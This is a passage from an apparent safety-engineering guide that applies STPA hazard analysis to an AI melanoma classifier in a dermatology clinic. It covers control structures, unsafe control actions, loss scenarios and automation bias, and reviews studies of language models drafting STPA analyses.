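Leveson and Thomas say that mixing up control and feedback usually has little effect on the results, because the team will find in step 4 the problems it missed in step 3. This is convincing for a wrong or late label, but less convincing for the clinic rule, because a team that has drawn the dermatologist as free to choose has little reason to look for such a rule.

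Drawing the classifier as a controller also tends to produce constraints that nobody can meet. "The classifier must not label a melanoma 'benign'" is a reasonable aim, but a classifier with a sensitivity of 98% will break it regularly. If the classifier is drawn as a source of feedback instead, the same error leads to a question the clinic can act on, which is how else the dermatologist could find out that the lesion is a melanoma. Hagiwara and colleagues treat the CADx system as an automated controller even though the clinician has the final say. This brings wrong diagnoses into the analysis early, in step 3, but makes the software look more powerful than it is.

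The team should draw the classifier as feedback if the dermatologist can freely disregard it, and as a controller if rules or targets make her follow it. The written policy may not settle which applies. Suppose she has to justify in writing every discharge after a "melanoma" label, but not after a "benign" one. The classifier then controls part of her decision, whatever its status in the policy. If the staff disagree about how free they are to disregard it, the team should draw both versions.

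### How the reading mode changes the loops

The clinic's diagram assumes concurrent reading. Other arrangements move the arrows, and each removes something that another arrangement provides.

| Arrangement | What the classifier does | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent reading | Gives its result during the examination | The comparison between an independent first opinion and the result |
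| Second reading | Gives its result after she has recorded a judgement | The classifier's influence on her first look |
| Triage | Determines the order in which she sees patients | Her control over how long each patient waits |
| Ordering tests | Orders a biopsy or further imaging itself | Her decision before the test |
| Closing cases | Discharges some patients itself | Her whole loop with those patients |

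Second reading keeps both the clinician's loop with the patient and her loop with the classifier, but only if she consults the classifier. If she may skip it whenever a lesion looks harmless to her, it will never check the discharges where a missed melanoma is most likely. The diagram should therefore include a rule for when she runs the classifier and another for what happens if she and the classifier disagree.

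In triage, the same software can appear twice in the control structure, because it first controls the queue and later, when the patient is in the room, its result may be only feedback. While the patient waits, the dermatologist receives no information about the lesion. If the patient phones to report that the mole has started bleeding, someone needs to receive the message and have the authority to bring the appointment forward.

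When an AI orders tests, the clinician loses the chance to prevent an unnecessary biopsy, but the biopsy at least produces a pathology report that can expose the error. A discharge produces no such evidence, so a classifier that discharges patients lacks the good feedback that some treatment software has. In another of Rismani and colleagues' cases, for example, an algorithm sets insulin doses and a sensor reports the patient's glucose back to it.

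DERM, which can discharge patients whose lesions it labels benign, is the closest real example. NHS England estimates that around 30% of cases could leave the urgent pathway this way. The only remaining sensor is then the patient, who must notice a change by eye after being told that the lesion is harmless. NICE calls for regular monitoring of the software's performance and suggests a national governance framework for local oversight. Monitoring adds a feedback loop around the software as a whole. It could reveal that DERM is missing more cancers than before, but probably too late for some of those patients. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that AI which carries out an entire function, from gathering data to acting on them, leaves people furthest out of the loop.

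A service can also change its arrangement over time. NICE's *Committee discussion* cites interviews with 18 healthcare professionals at four hospital trusts. The interviewees found it reassuring that a professional reviewed DERM's assessments, but would accept an eventual end to the review if the data supported it. Ending the review would remove a controller, so a team that had analysed the service with the review in place would need to repeat steps 3 and 4 before the review ends.

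### The dermatologist's two process models

The dermatologist needs one set of beliefs about the patient and another about the classifier. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) makes a similar distinction for drivers. It models a human controller's beliefs about the environment, the automation and the process under control, and separately models how these beliefs form. The team should list both sets in the dermatologist's box on the diagram, along with what updates each.

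The clinician's model of the patient covers whether the lesion is likely to be a melanoma, whether it has changed and whether the patient will return for follow-up. She updates this model within minutes from the examination and the patient's account, and later from a pathology report if she orders a biopsy.

Her model of the classifier covers how often it is wrong, on which lesions and skin types, and what its score means. She forms it from the supplier's figures and her training, then revises it with experience. How much weight she should give the classifier's label also depends on her own skill. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, reports on a study in which an AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than experts. A trainee and a consultant in the same clinic could therefore be right to give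 the same label different weight.

Clinicians' experience is a poor guide to the classifier's reliability because its false positives are more visible to them than the cancers it misses. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed the first three months of DERM referrals at a hospital department in north-west England. The software had a sensitivity of 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists, but only 46.5% of its positive results were correct, compared with 62.1% of theirs. A dermatologist who biopsies the lesions it flags would find it wrong more often than right and could easily conclude that its "melanoma" label deserves little weight, even though it detects a larger share of cancers than dermatologists do.

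The clinician sees much less evidence of the cancers the classifier misses, because a wrongly discharged patient may not return for years, if at all. In a thousand urgent referrals, a fall in sensitivity from 98% to 90% would raise the number of missed cancers from about one to six. She would notice only if she had biopsied those lesions against the classifier's advice or if the patients came back to her. Meanwhile, every wrong "benign" she accepts adds to her impression that the software is reliable.

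Audits can have the same gap. The DERM study relied particularly on comparisons with pathology results, which exist only for sampled lesions. To learn about the rest, the clinic would need a list of discharged patients who were later diagnosed with melanoma, there or elsewhere. If nobody provides one, the team should mark that feedback arrow as missing and consider it in step 4.

### What learned models and agents add

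Rismani and colleagues call their adaptation PHASE, for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. They based it on case studies of the sepsis model, the insulin algorithm and software that generates images from text. They found that the steps of STPA can be applied to AI, but that they are harder to apply to models that learn from data, because these models are opaque, their capabilities are uncertain and their outputs are complex.

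Opacity leaves part of the diagram blank, because the team can't write down the rule that links the inputs of the dermatologist's classifier to its outputs, as it could for a conventional program. It can record only the inputs, the outputs and the test results. Opacity varies a good deal between systems. An analyst can inspect the workings of the sepsis model, for example, because it is a linear regression. The classifier's capability is also uncertain. No specification lists every kind of lesion it handles well, so the dermatologist can't simply adopt the supplier's figure as her belief. Complex outputs should have several arrows, one each for the label, the score and the heat map, because she can misunderstand one while reading the others correctly.

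A model's capabilities can also change when the supplier retrains or updates it. The diagram should therefore state which software version it describes, and the team should review the diagram after each update.

Some of this is a change of emphasis, since Leveson and Thomas already allow software to control one part of a system while being controlled by another. PHASE's most useful advice is to treat these roles as dependent on context. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' choices, and that control and feedback are a crude way to describe people making decisions together. None of their cases involves an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps, often using a language model.

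*Virtual Speech Therapist* (2026) describes a clinical agent that detects stuttering, then drafts and refines a therapy plan. A speech-language pathologist approves the plan, rejects it or asks for changes. The control structure is simple to draw, with the clinician above the agent and her three possible responses as the control actions. The agent sends its plan up to her as feedback, and nothing reaches the patient until she acts.

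*MedicalOS* (2025) covers much more of the clinical workflow. Its agents question patients, retrieve records, refer patients to specialists, write reports and recommend medication. Clinicians have search and navigation tools for checking this work. In such a system, the clinician may learn about the patient mainly through the agent she is supposed to supervise. If the agent doesn't ask about a changing mole, its summary won't mention one but may still look complete. The team should draw at least one source of patient information that bypasses the agent, or record that there is none.

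The AI may contain its own control structure. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a taxonomy of language-model agents, describes systems in which a central controller assigns subtasks and checks the results, and others in which specialised agents route tasks among themselves without one. The team can start by drawing the AI as a single box, then add its internal structure if responsibility for a check depends on it. If there is no central controller, the team may find that no agent was responsible for catching an error that any of them could have caught.

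Agents also give clinicians more to base their trust on. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians compared the intermediate reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model working as an agent with that of a non-agentic version, and trusted the agent more. The reasoning therefore needs an arrow into the clinician's model of the AI's reliability, separate from the arrow for the diagnosis. If the agent gives persuasive reasoning for a wrong diagnosis, the clinician may become more confident in both the diagnosis and the agent.

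## Finding the unsafe control actions

In step 3, the team works out when each control action in the diagram would put a patient in danger. Designers would leave out an action that was always unsafe, so most of the work is finding the contexts in which an ordinary action becomes an unsafe control action (UCA).

### Four types and one sentence

There are four types of UCA: the action is not provided, it is provided, it is provided at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it is stopped too soon or continued for too long. Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete, although some types have variants. An action with a parameter, such as the interval before a follow-up visit, can be excessive, insufficient or in the wrong direction. If the dermatologist books a patient with a changing mole for a visit in twelve months when three would have been right, she has provided the action with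 an excessive interval. This doesn't count as "too late", because she made the booking on the right day.

Duration matters only for continuous actions. An aircraft's automatic brake may send one continuous command, which can stop too soon. If it sends separate commands to start and stop braking, the same danger appears as a stop command sent too early. Similarly, if a clinical team models "monitor the lesion" as a continuous action, the danger is that monitoring stops too soon. If the team models separate visits, the danger is that the patient is discharged too early. Either model works if the team uses it consistently.

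Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, his doctoral thesis, divides every UCA into a source, a type, a control action and a context. The handbook adds a link to the hazards:

| Source | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dermatologist | provides | discharge without a biopsy | when the lesion is a melanoma | H-A |

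H-A is the hazard that a patient with a melanoma leaves the clinic's care without a biopsy or a planned follow-up. The clinic's other hazards are a melanoma that stays untreated beyond the time limit (H-B) and a biopsy that the findings do not justify (H-C).

Analysts make the most mistakes in the context. It has to describe what is true, not what the controller believes. "The dermatologist discharges a patient whose lesion she wrongly thinks is harmless" includes an explanation, which belongs in step 4, and leaves out wrong discharges that happen for other reasons. Analysts also put the outcome where the context should be, as in "the dermatologist discharges a patient, who later dies", and a designer can't tell from this when the discharge must not happen.

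According to Leveson and Thomas, a UCA stays in the analysis even if a safeguard exists, because STPA assumes the worst case. Teams are often tempted to delete such UCAs. For example, the clinic may tell every discharged patient to come back if the mole changes, which might make a wrong discharge seem harmless, but in the worst case the patient doesn't notice the change. The clinic would also want to prevent wrong discharges even if every patient did come back.

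### Three actions from the clinic

In the clinic's diagram, the classifier's result is feedback, so strictly it does not belong in step 3. It is still worth analysing as an action, because someone has to decide what the software displays and when.

| Control action | Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Show the result | Not provided | The classifier does not show a result when the lesion is a melanoma that looks harmless through the dermoscope [H-A, H-B] |
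| | Provided | The classifier shows "benign" when the lesion is a melanoma [H-A] |
| | Too early | The classifier shows a correct "benign" for one mole before the dermatologist has examined the rest of the skin, when another mole is a melanoma [H-A] |
| | Too late | The classifier shows a correct "melanoma" when the patient has already gone home [H-A, H-B] |
| | Too long | The classifier goes on showing "benign" for one mole when the dermatologist has moved on to another, which is a melanoma [H-A] |
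| Ask for an explanation | Not provided | The dermatologist does not ask for an explanation when the classifier has labelled a melanoma "benign" because of a pen mark beside it [H-A] |
| | Provided | The dermatologist asks for an explanation when the classifier has labelled a melanoma "benign" and the heat map highlights its irregular border [H-A] |
| | Too late | The dermatologist asks for an explanation after discharging a patient whose lesion is a melanoma [H-A] |
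| | Duration | Not applicable, because a request has no duration |
| Discharge the patient | Not provided | The dermatologist does not discharge patients with harmless lesions when patients with melanomas need the same appointments [H-B] |
| | Provided | The dermatologist discharges the patient without a biopsy when the lesion is a melanoma [H-A] |
| | Too early | The dermatologist discharges the patient after a biopsy but before the pathology report arrives, when the lesion is a melanoma [H-B] |
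| | Duration | Not applicable, because a discharge happens at one moment |

A team might easily have left two of these cells empty. One is for asking for an explanation, which can be unsafe even though it sounds like good practice. The dermatologist who sent a patient with melanoma home had looked at the heat map, and it made the wrong label more convincing. The clinic can't sensibly forbid her to ask, so any remedy will have to change what the explanation shows. The other cell is for failing to discharge a patient, which can endanger people further back in the queue. A team could miss that danger if it thinks only of the patient being held.

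The table has no entry for a false "melanoma" label. If the clinic treats the label as a finding that justifies a biopsy, the resulting biopsy isn't a hazard under H-C, even though it leaves the patient with an unnecessary wound. This suggests that step 1 missed a hazard. More than half of DERM's positive results were wrong in the hospital study from north-west England, so a clinic using similar software might add a hazard about the overall rate of biopsies on harmless lesions.

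### When a correct result comes too early

A wrong label is unsafe whenever it appears, so it belongs under "provided". The timing type is for actions that would be safe at another moment, which can include showing a correct label.

Suppose a patient has two moles, and the paler one is a melanoma. The nurse photographs the darker one, and the classifier correctly labels it "benign". The label does no harm if the dermatologist sees it after she has looked over the patient's skin. But if it is on the screen when she walks in, she may consider the matter settled and pay little attention to the paler mole.

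Showing results early can also cause harm gradually. A dermatologist who always sees the software's result before assessing the case herself may stop forming her own opinion after a hundred correct results, and a later patient could be harmed when the result is wrong. STPA can account for this because the context of a control action can include previous actions, but only experiments on reading order can show how large the effect is. Because the software can't identify which of its results are wrong, a rule about timing has to apply to all of them.

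Such a rule needs a more precise condition than "too early". Thomas gives the example of a space station whose robotic arm captures a visiting vehicle too early. An engineer can do much more with "the arm captures the vehicle while its thrusters are on". In the clinic, "too early" could become "before the dermatologist has recorded her own judgement of the patient's skin". The software can check that a record exists but not that she has formed a view, and on a busy afternoon she might enter "not suspicious" just to unlock the result.

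The context also limits the rule. If a "melanoma" label moves a waiting patient up the queue, withholding it until a dermatologist has examined the lesion would cause the delay described in H-B. The rule should therefore apply to what the dermatologist sees during the examination, not to the sorting of referrals.

### Working through the contexts

Teams that brainstorm contexts tend to stop when they run out of ideas. Thomas proposes a more systematic method in his thesis. The analyst splits the context into variables, lists the possible values of each, and checks whether the action would be hazardous under each combination.

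Thomas demonstrates the method on a controller that opens train doors. The train is either moving or stopped, in an emergency or not, and at a platform or not, which makes eight combinations. Some variables don't matter in some situations, such as the train's position while it is moving, so five rows cover all eight combinations. The method also exposes a conflict in an emergency on a moving train, when opening the doors may injure passengers but keeping them closed may trap them. Thomas suggests letting passengers escape into the next carriage while the train brakes.

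For the discharge of a patient without a biopsy, three variables seem relevant:

- the lesion is malignant or benign
- the classifier's output is "melanoma", "benign" or none
- the dermatologist's own reading is suspicious, not suspicious or not made

This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 contexts. Each row below covers two, one with a malignant lesion and one with a benign lesion. The last column shows the same analysis for ordering a biopsy, assuming the clinic considers a biopsy justified if the classifier outputs "melanoma" or the dermatologist finds the lesion suspicious.

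| Classifier's output | Dermatologist's reading | Discharge, lesion malignant | Discharge, lesion benign | Biopsy, either lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Melanoma" | Suspicious | H-A | No hazard | No hazard |
| "Melanoma" | Not suspicious | H-A | No hazard | No hazard |
| "Melanoma" | Not made | H-A | No hazard | No hazard |
| "Benign" | Suspicious | H-A | No hazard | No hazard |
| "Benign" | Not suspicious | H-A | No hazard | H-C |
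| "Benign" | Not made | H-A | No hazard | H-C |
| None | Suspicious | H-A | No hazard | No hazard |
| None | Not suspicious | H-A | No hazard | H-C |
| None | Not made | H-A | No hazard | H-C |

Discharge is hazardous in nine of the 18 contexts, the nine in which the lesion is malignant. The classifier's output and the dermatologist's reading don't affect whether discharge is hazardous, so the 18 contexts reduce to two. The only remaining UCA is that the dermatologist discharges the patient without a biopsy when the lesion is a melanoma.

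The other two variables help explain why she would do it, so they belong in the loss scenarios of step 4. A "benign" label with a suspicious reading suggests that the dermatologist deferred to the software, and a "melanoma" label with a reading of "not suspicious" suggests that she overruled it. A team that included these details in the UCAs would write nine UCAs for the same danger.

The table's column for benign lesions may look wrong because it lists no hazard when a dermatologist discharges a patient without examining the lesion or running the classifier. The entry is correct for this patient, but the dermatologist couldn't have known the lesion was benign. Thomas points out that a controller's process model must include at least the variables that make an action hazardous. Here the only such variable is whether the lesion is benign, which the dermatologist can't observe directly and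 estimates from her own reading and the classifier's output.

For a biopsy, by contrast, it makes no difference whether the lesion is malignant, because H-C concerns what the findings justify. Ordering a biopsy is hazardous in eight of the 18 contexts, and in four of those the lesion is malignant. In these four, discharge leads to H-A and biopsy leads to H-C, the same kind of conflict as with the train doors. If the dermatologist hasn't examined the lesion, she can resolve the conflict by examining it. If she has and found nothing suspicious, a planned follow-up avoids both hazards, provided it comes soon enough to avoid H-B as well.

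But she can't tell these patients from the many with harmless moles and the same reassuring findings, and the clinic can't follow up everyone. It needs a variable that was missing from the table, such as whether the patient says the mole has changed. Thomas acknowledges that the method depends on the analyst to think of the right variables, and he suggests starting with those mentioned in the hazards. For a proton therapy machine, the hazard that the beam hits a prohibited area gives two variables, the area about to receive radiation and the area that must not receive it. H-A gives the state of the lesion, whether there has been a biopsy, and whether a follow-up is planned.

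The tables grow quickly. Adding the patient's account (changed or unchanged) and three groups of skin tone would turn 18 contexts into 108, and the discharge would still depend on one variable. Thomas calls the manual procedure "brute force" and developed ways to automate it. A clinical team can avoid most of this work by adding variables one at a time and, if a variable never changes an answer, moving it to the notes for step 4.

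### The 12 UCAs of the dermoscopy study

Hagiwara and colleagues had five control actions and four types of UCA to consider, which makes 20 combinations. They identified 12 UCAs, so at least eight combinations have none. Some of those may be correctly empty, but Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to check every type they have assumed does not apply. The study has 2.4 UCAs per control action, whereas Hindmarsh and colleagues found about five and Foote and colleagues about four. Like the counts of scenarios, these ratios only suggest where UCAs may be missing.

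The article describes five of the UCAs in its main text, leaves the full list to an appendix, and shows in a table which UCAs each design guideline addresses:

| Guideline | UCAs | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| G1: clear explanations | 7, 8, 9 | Clinicians misread unclear or misleading explanations |
| G2: visible status and reliability | 2, 3, 4 | Results come late, or the system's confidence is unclear |
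| G3: explanations on request | 5, 6 | Clinicians understand the result incompletely |
| G4: calibrated trust | 10, 11, 12 | Clinicians rely on the system too much or too little |
| G5: consistent explanations | 8 | Explanations conflict |
| G6: low mental load | 6, 10 | Clinicians tire of making decisions |

UCA-1 doesn't appear in this table. The numbering seems to follow the order of the control actions, which begins with the system providing a diagnosis, so UCA-1 is probably the system failing to provide one. If so, the study identifies this danger but doesn't assign it to a guideline. The status indicators under G2 might help, though readers have to infer this.

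The five descriptions in the main text are summaries, and the appendix may word the UCAs more fully. Testing the summaries against the four-part sentence is still useful because readers will reuse them.

| UCA | Description in the article | What is missing | A wording with all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system provides incorrect or misleading output | A context that shows when the output is wrong | The system provides the label "benign" when the lesion is a melanoma [H-A] |
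| 8 | Incomplete or unclear explanations may lead to misinterpretation | A context; an outcome takes its place | The explanation module provides one heat map when the lesion is a melanoma labelled "benign" and a second method would highlight a different area [H-A] |
| 10 | The clinician does not adequately review or verify the output | A context and an observable action | The clinician does not ask a colleague to look at the lesion when the system has labelled a melanoma "benign" [H-A] |
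| 11 | The clinician relies on the output without verifying the reasoning | A control action | The clinician discharges the patient without a biopsy when the lesion is a melanoma [H-A] |
| 12 | The clinician disregards the system's recommendations entirely | A control action and a context | The same as for UCA-11 |

"Over-relies" describes an attitude rather than a control action. An observer in the clinic could see the clinician discharge the patient, but could not say when the over-reliance happened. "Disregards the software" has the same problem. Neither relying on the software nor disregarding it is always unsafe, since a clinician protects the patient by relying on a correct "melanoma" or by disregarding a wrong "benign".

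Once UCA-11 and UCA-12 each have a control action and a context, they turn out to be the same unsafe action with opposite explanations. The context table gave the same result. Hagiwara and colleagues could answer that their readers design screens, and that a designer can do more about over-reliance than about "discharge". That justifies keeping over-reliance prominent in step 4, but not listing it as an action in step 3.

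Even skilled teams benefit from this kind of checking. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded analysis that had disappointed its sponsor even though the team was very talented.

### Letting a language model write the draft

Going through every action and type is tedious, so it is a natural task for a language model. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues tried this with the handbook's aircraft braking system in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). They gave GPT-4o the control structure, losses, hazards and some sample UCAs, and asked for 50 more. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. Siddique reports in *The Competence Shadow* (2026) that about half of the UCAs from ChatGPT-4 in an earlier study by Charalampidou and colleagues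 needed expert correction.

The figure of 39 out of 50 is probably too high. In one of the UCAs that Raeisdanaei and colleagues print, the brake control unit does not engage automatic braking "when required". That phrase is worded as a context but doesn't specify when braking is required. GPT-4o also linked this UCA to the hazard of aircraft flying too close together, which has little to do with braking on a runway. The annotators also seem to have been lenient. In a parallel test, they accepted 49 of 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful, including one about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The prompt had included hazards from unrelated systems. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the handbook's examples in training.

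Their score doesn't account for what the model left out. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) addresses omissions with a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type. The model has to fill each slot with a UCA or explain why none applies. The study tested five models on a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 UCAs per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Each model also drew up its own control structure, so much of the difference may come from how many controllers and actions each one included.

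The slots guarantee that the model considers every type of UCA, but not every context. Each slot holds one UCA, whereas the handbook's braking example has three under "provided" alone. Eight answers from DeepSeek-V3 also broke off partway, and the tool marked those slots "not applicable" and recorded this in its log. A reviewer who skipped the "not applicable" entries would have missed eight slots that nobody had analysed.

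Other studies found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that language models worked effectively through a checklist of UCA types. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA on their own, and found that the models did not apply systems thinking or follow up on their earlier outputs.

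Newer models do better. When Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered all eight of the principles the team had derived for governing such tools, while GPT-4o and its smaller version recovered three. The error rates from 2025 therefore probably overstate those of current models.

Better models may also make the remaining errors harder to notice. In an early trial described in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) needed 22 rounds of correction to get two acceptable hazards for a satellite. The timings are out of date, but he worried mainly that most of the wrong results would have looked reasonable to someone without training in STPA. "When required" is an error of this kind.

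Siddique argues that the order of work matters more than the quality of the AI model. He estimates that an analyst who starts from an AI draft spends 60 to 70% of the available time checking what is there, which leaves little time to look for what is missing. This is like a dermatologist seeing the classifier's label before she has looked at the lesion. Siddique suggests two alternatives that resemble second reading. The team and the AI can work separately and merge their results, or the team can write its own analysis first and then ask the AI for gaps. These recommendations are based on a mathematical model of how analysts behave, not on an experiment with them.

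For the clinic, it makes sense to fill in the table by hand, since a handful of control actions is manageable, and then ask a model for contexts the team has missed. Each suggestion should pass the four-part test before it goes in the table. The team should also keep its own UCAs that the model doesn't produce, because Siddique expects analysts to abandon such findings too easily.

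## Explaining how an unsafe action comes about

The central unsafe control action from step 3 of the clinic's analysis is that the dermatologist discharges a patient without a biopsy when the lesion is a melanoma. No competent dermatologist would do this knowingly. In step 4, the team works out what could lead her to do it, and how a patient with a melanoma could end up at home even if she decided correctly. Each of these explanations is called a loss scenario.

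Analysts used to look for scenarios by working through a diagram of the control loop that listed typical flaws beside each part. Some complained that this felt ad hoc compared with the strict wording of unsafe control actions (UCAs). *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sets out a more formal procedure.

### Four places in the control loop

For each UCA, the analyst fills in four templates, one for each part of the loop where things can go wrong.

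| Class of scenario | Template | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The controller gives the unsafe action although an input correctly indicated the context | The dermatologist sees an irregular border through the dermoscope, but lets a "benign" label outweigh it and discharges the patient |
| Unsafe feedback | The context is true, but the controller's inputs do not adequately indicate it | The melanoma has almost no pigment. It looks harmless through the dermoscope, the classifier labels it "benign", and nobody asks whether it has grown |
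| Unsafe control path | The controller does not give the unsafe action, but the process receives it | The dermatologist orders a biopsy, but the order form resets to "discharge" when she corrects the patient's address, and the appointments staff close the case |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The process does not receive the unsafe action, but behaves as if it had | The dermatologist orders a follow-up and the staff book it, but the patient saw "benign" on the screen and stays away, and nobody contacts him |

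The classes come from a few yes-or-no questions. Did the dermatologist discharge the patient? If she did, did any input correctly indicate a melanoma? If she didn't, did a discharge reach the appointments staff anyway? Any way the patient drops out of care must fall into one of the four classes. Thomas suggests that this structure could support mathematical proofs of coverage, but such a proof would apply only to the classes. Finding the causes within a class depends on what the team and its experts can think of.

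In the last two rows, the dermatologist decides correctly. A more accurate classifier would do nothing for the patient whose biopsy order disappeared.

In the accident described at the start, the clinician noticed the irregular border and still sent the patient home, which is unsafe controller behaviour. But the classifier's wrong label was also an input to her decision. Under Thomas's stopping rule, the analysis of the controller ends once it has identified the input that would trigger the action, and the reasons that input was wrong go under unsafe feedback. The team therefore records "she let the label outweigh the border" under unsafe controller behaviour and "the classifier labels a melanoma 'benign'" under unsafe feedback, and can work on them separately.

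In every class, the analyst looks for failures and also for causes that involve no failure. Causes without a failure are harder to find, and Thomas uses the Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signal to show how to reason backwards to them. If the leg sensor was working as specified, it must have received a vibration above its threshold. The analyst can then ask the engineers specifically what could shake the legs that hard during the descent. Two answers are the legs unfolding and the forces from the parachute.

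The same reasoning works for the classifier. If it is working as specified and returns "benign" for a melanoma, the photograph must share features with the harmless moles it learned from. Asked what could cause this, the dermatologists and the supplier's engineer might suggest a lack of pigment, a crop that cuts off the irregular edge, hair across the lesion, or a camera update that changed the colours. On real projects, Thomas's experts came up with answers like these in under 15 minutes.

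Thomas reports that every application of the procedure so far has found critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked, including flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. He concedes that it has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that nobody knows whether it takes longer to carry out. These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence for this procedure than they seem, because a second look by almost any method would probably find something new. His slides describe no comparison that would separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of looking again.

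### What the dermatologist believed, and why

The template for unsafe controller behaviour leaves open why a sensible person would act this way, and the STPA handbook gives little help with that question. *Engineering for humans*, France's 2017 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added a model of the human controller to fill this gap. The analyst asks how the person chose the action, what they believed about the system, and how they came to believe it, to show why the unsafe action may have looked appropriate at the time. A conference paper, *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017), applied the model to the pilots of Air France 447, an airliner that stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

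*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest worked example. It starts from a driver who does not brake when the computer parking the car fails to react to an obstacle. The driver may be wrong about the state of the system (he thinks it is on when it has switched itself off), about its behaviour (he thinks it will brake by itself) or about the environment (he thinks the obstacle is not in the car's path). The analyst then asks why the driver believed this. Perhaps he didn't notice the system switching off, or noticed but didn't understand what had happened.

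A driver who knows about the obstacle may still fail to brake. He may not know that the pedal works during automatic parking, he may try to switch the system off instead, or he may be waiting for it to act. These are flaws in how he chooses an action, so better information about the obstacle would not fix them.

For the dermatologist, the automation is the classifier, and the environment includes the kind of patients the clinic sees and how busy it is. Her beliefs about the classifier need the most analysis because she gets little feedback to correct them. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, matches each way a belief can be wrong with the feedback behind it, using the same four types as for unsafe control actions.

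| Flaw in updating | The dermatologist's belief | The feedback behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | The supplier's sensitivity of 98% holds for all her patients | Nobody reports missed melanomas to her |
| Updated wrongly | The classifier has taken the irregular border into account | The heat map highlights the border |
| Updated too late | The classifier handles lesions with little pigment well, a belief she gives up only after years of use | She hears of missed cancers only when patients return |
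| Stops updating too soon | The classifier still performs as it did in its trial month | The clinic compared labels with pathology reports only during the trial, and the supplier has since changed the software |

Green and colleagues also distinguish between believing that nothing is in the way and believing that one doesn't know. The second belief may prompt a check, such as another look or a biopsy in dermatology, so a label with a score of 91% can do harm by ending the dermatologist's doubt. The team should include "I don't know" among her possible beliefs and ask what on the screen could remove it.

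Their comparison of four parking systems suggests that better automation does not necessarily simplify the human's role. For a system that only steers, they found 42 unsafe actions for the driver and 5 for the computer. For one that also brakes, accelerates, changes gear and detects obstacles, they found 44 for the driver and 28 for the computer.

Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021) criticise the model in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, which applies France's questions to truck drivers at a Dutch port who ignore signs diverting them from closed terminals. The questions helped them derive more than 400 scenarios from 92 UCAs, but they found that an answer to one question often answers the others too, since what a driver believes shapes what he chooses. They also object that people do not run a fixed algorithm on incoming data. People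 try things out and check for themselves, so a driver may head for a closed terminal to see whether it is really closed.

The overlap does little harm if the team uses the questions as prompts and doesn't try to file every scenario under exactly one. The other objection suggests a scenario the clinic could easily miss, in which the dermatologist doubts a "melanoma" label, photographs the mole again from a slightly different angle, gets "benign", and stops there.

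Harrington goes further than France and offers 113 scenario prompts: 46 on controller behaviour, 33 on feedback, 17 on the control path and 17 on the controlled process. She wrote them mainly for managers and organisations, and leaves out skill-based behaviour, which is fast, practised and needs little conscious thought. A dermatologist probably dismisses many harmless moles this way. A clinic that uses Harrington's prompts should therefore also keep France's question about whether the person took a familiar action where it didn't fit.

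### Taking automation bias apart

"Automation bias" describes what the clinician did but not why. As a loss scenario, it is not much more useful than "human error", because the team cannot tell from it what to change. The team can use the model of the human controller to break automation bias down into causes that call for different remedies.

| Cause | Part of the model | In the clinic | Where a remedy might lie |
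|---|---|---|---|
| No time to check | Choice of action | She has doubts about the label, but eight patients are waiting | The appointment schedule |
| Trust learned from easy cases | Belief about the automation | The classifier has been right about hundreds of plainly harmless moles, so she expects it to be right about a difficult one | Practice on difficult cases with known answers |
| An explanation that looks like evidence | Updating of beliefs | She treats the heat map as a second opinion that agrees with the label | What the explanation shows |
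| A score that looks like a probability | Updating of beliefs | She reads 91% as the chance that the lesion is harmless | How the supplier calculates and labels the score |

Time pressure can make safeguards fail as well as causing clinicians to make mistakes. Harrington imagines a hospital whose managers, worried about missed laboratory results, require clinicians to acknowledge every result within an hour. To avoid a reprimand, clinicians get into the habit of acknowledging results before reading them properly. A clinic that adds an "I have checked this result" box to an already full afternoon should expect the same.

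Trust learned from easy cases is harder to argue against because it is reasonable. Two of Harrington's prompts describe people skipping a check because they rarely find errors or because earlier checks never changed their decision. If one "benign" label in 200 is wrong, 199 out of 200 checks will confirm the label. Even if the dermatologist learned the truth about every lesion immediately, she would have a 61% chance of seeing a hundred "benign" labels without an error (0.995^100). A reminder to stay vigilant doesn't change that experience. She could also have cleared most of those moles unaided, so the classifier's record on them is little evidence of how it performs on difficult lesions, where she would most like its help.

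The heat map causes a different problem. In another of Harrington's prompts, a person trusts several inputs because they seem independent, when an error in one carries over to the rest. The label and the heat map come from the same network and the same photograph. The patient's remark that the mole has doubled in size is independent of both, and should count for more than a second output from the software. More time would not solve this, since the dermatologist might spend it studying the heat map.

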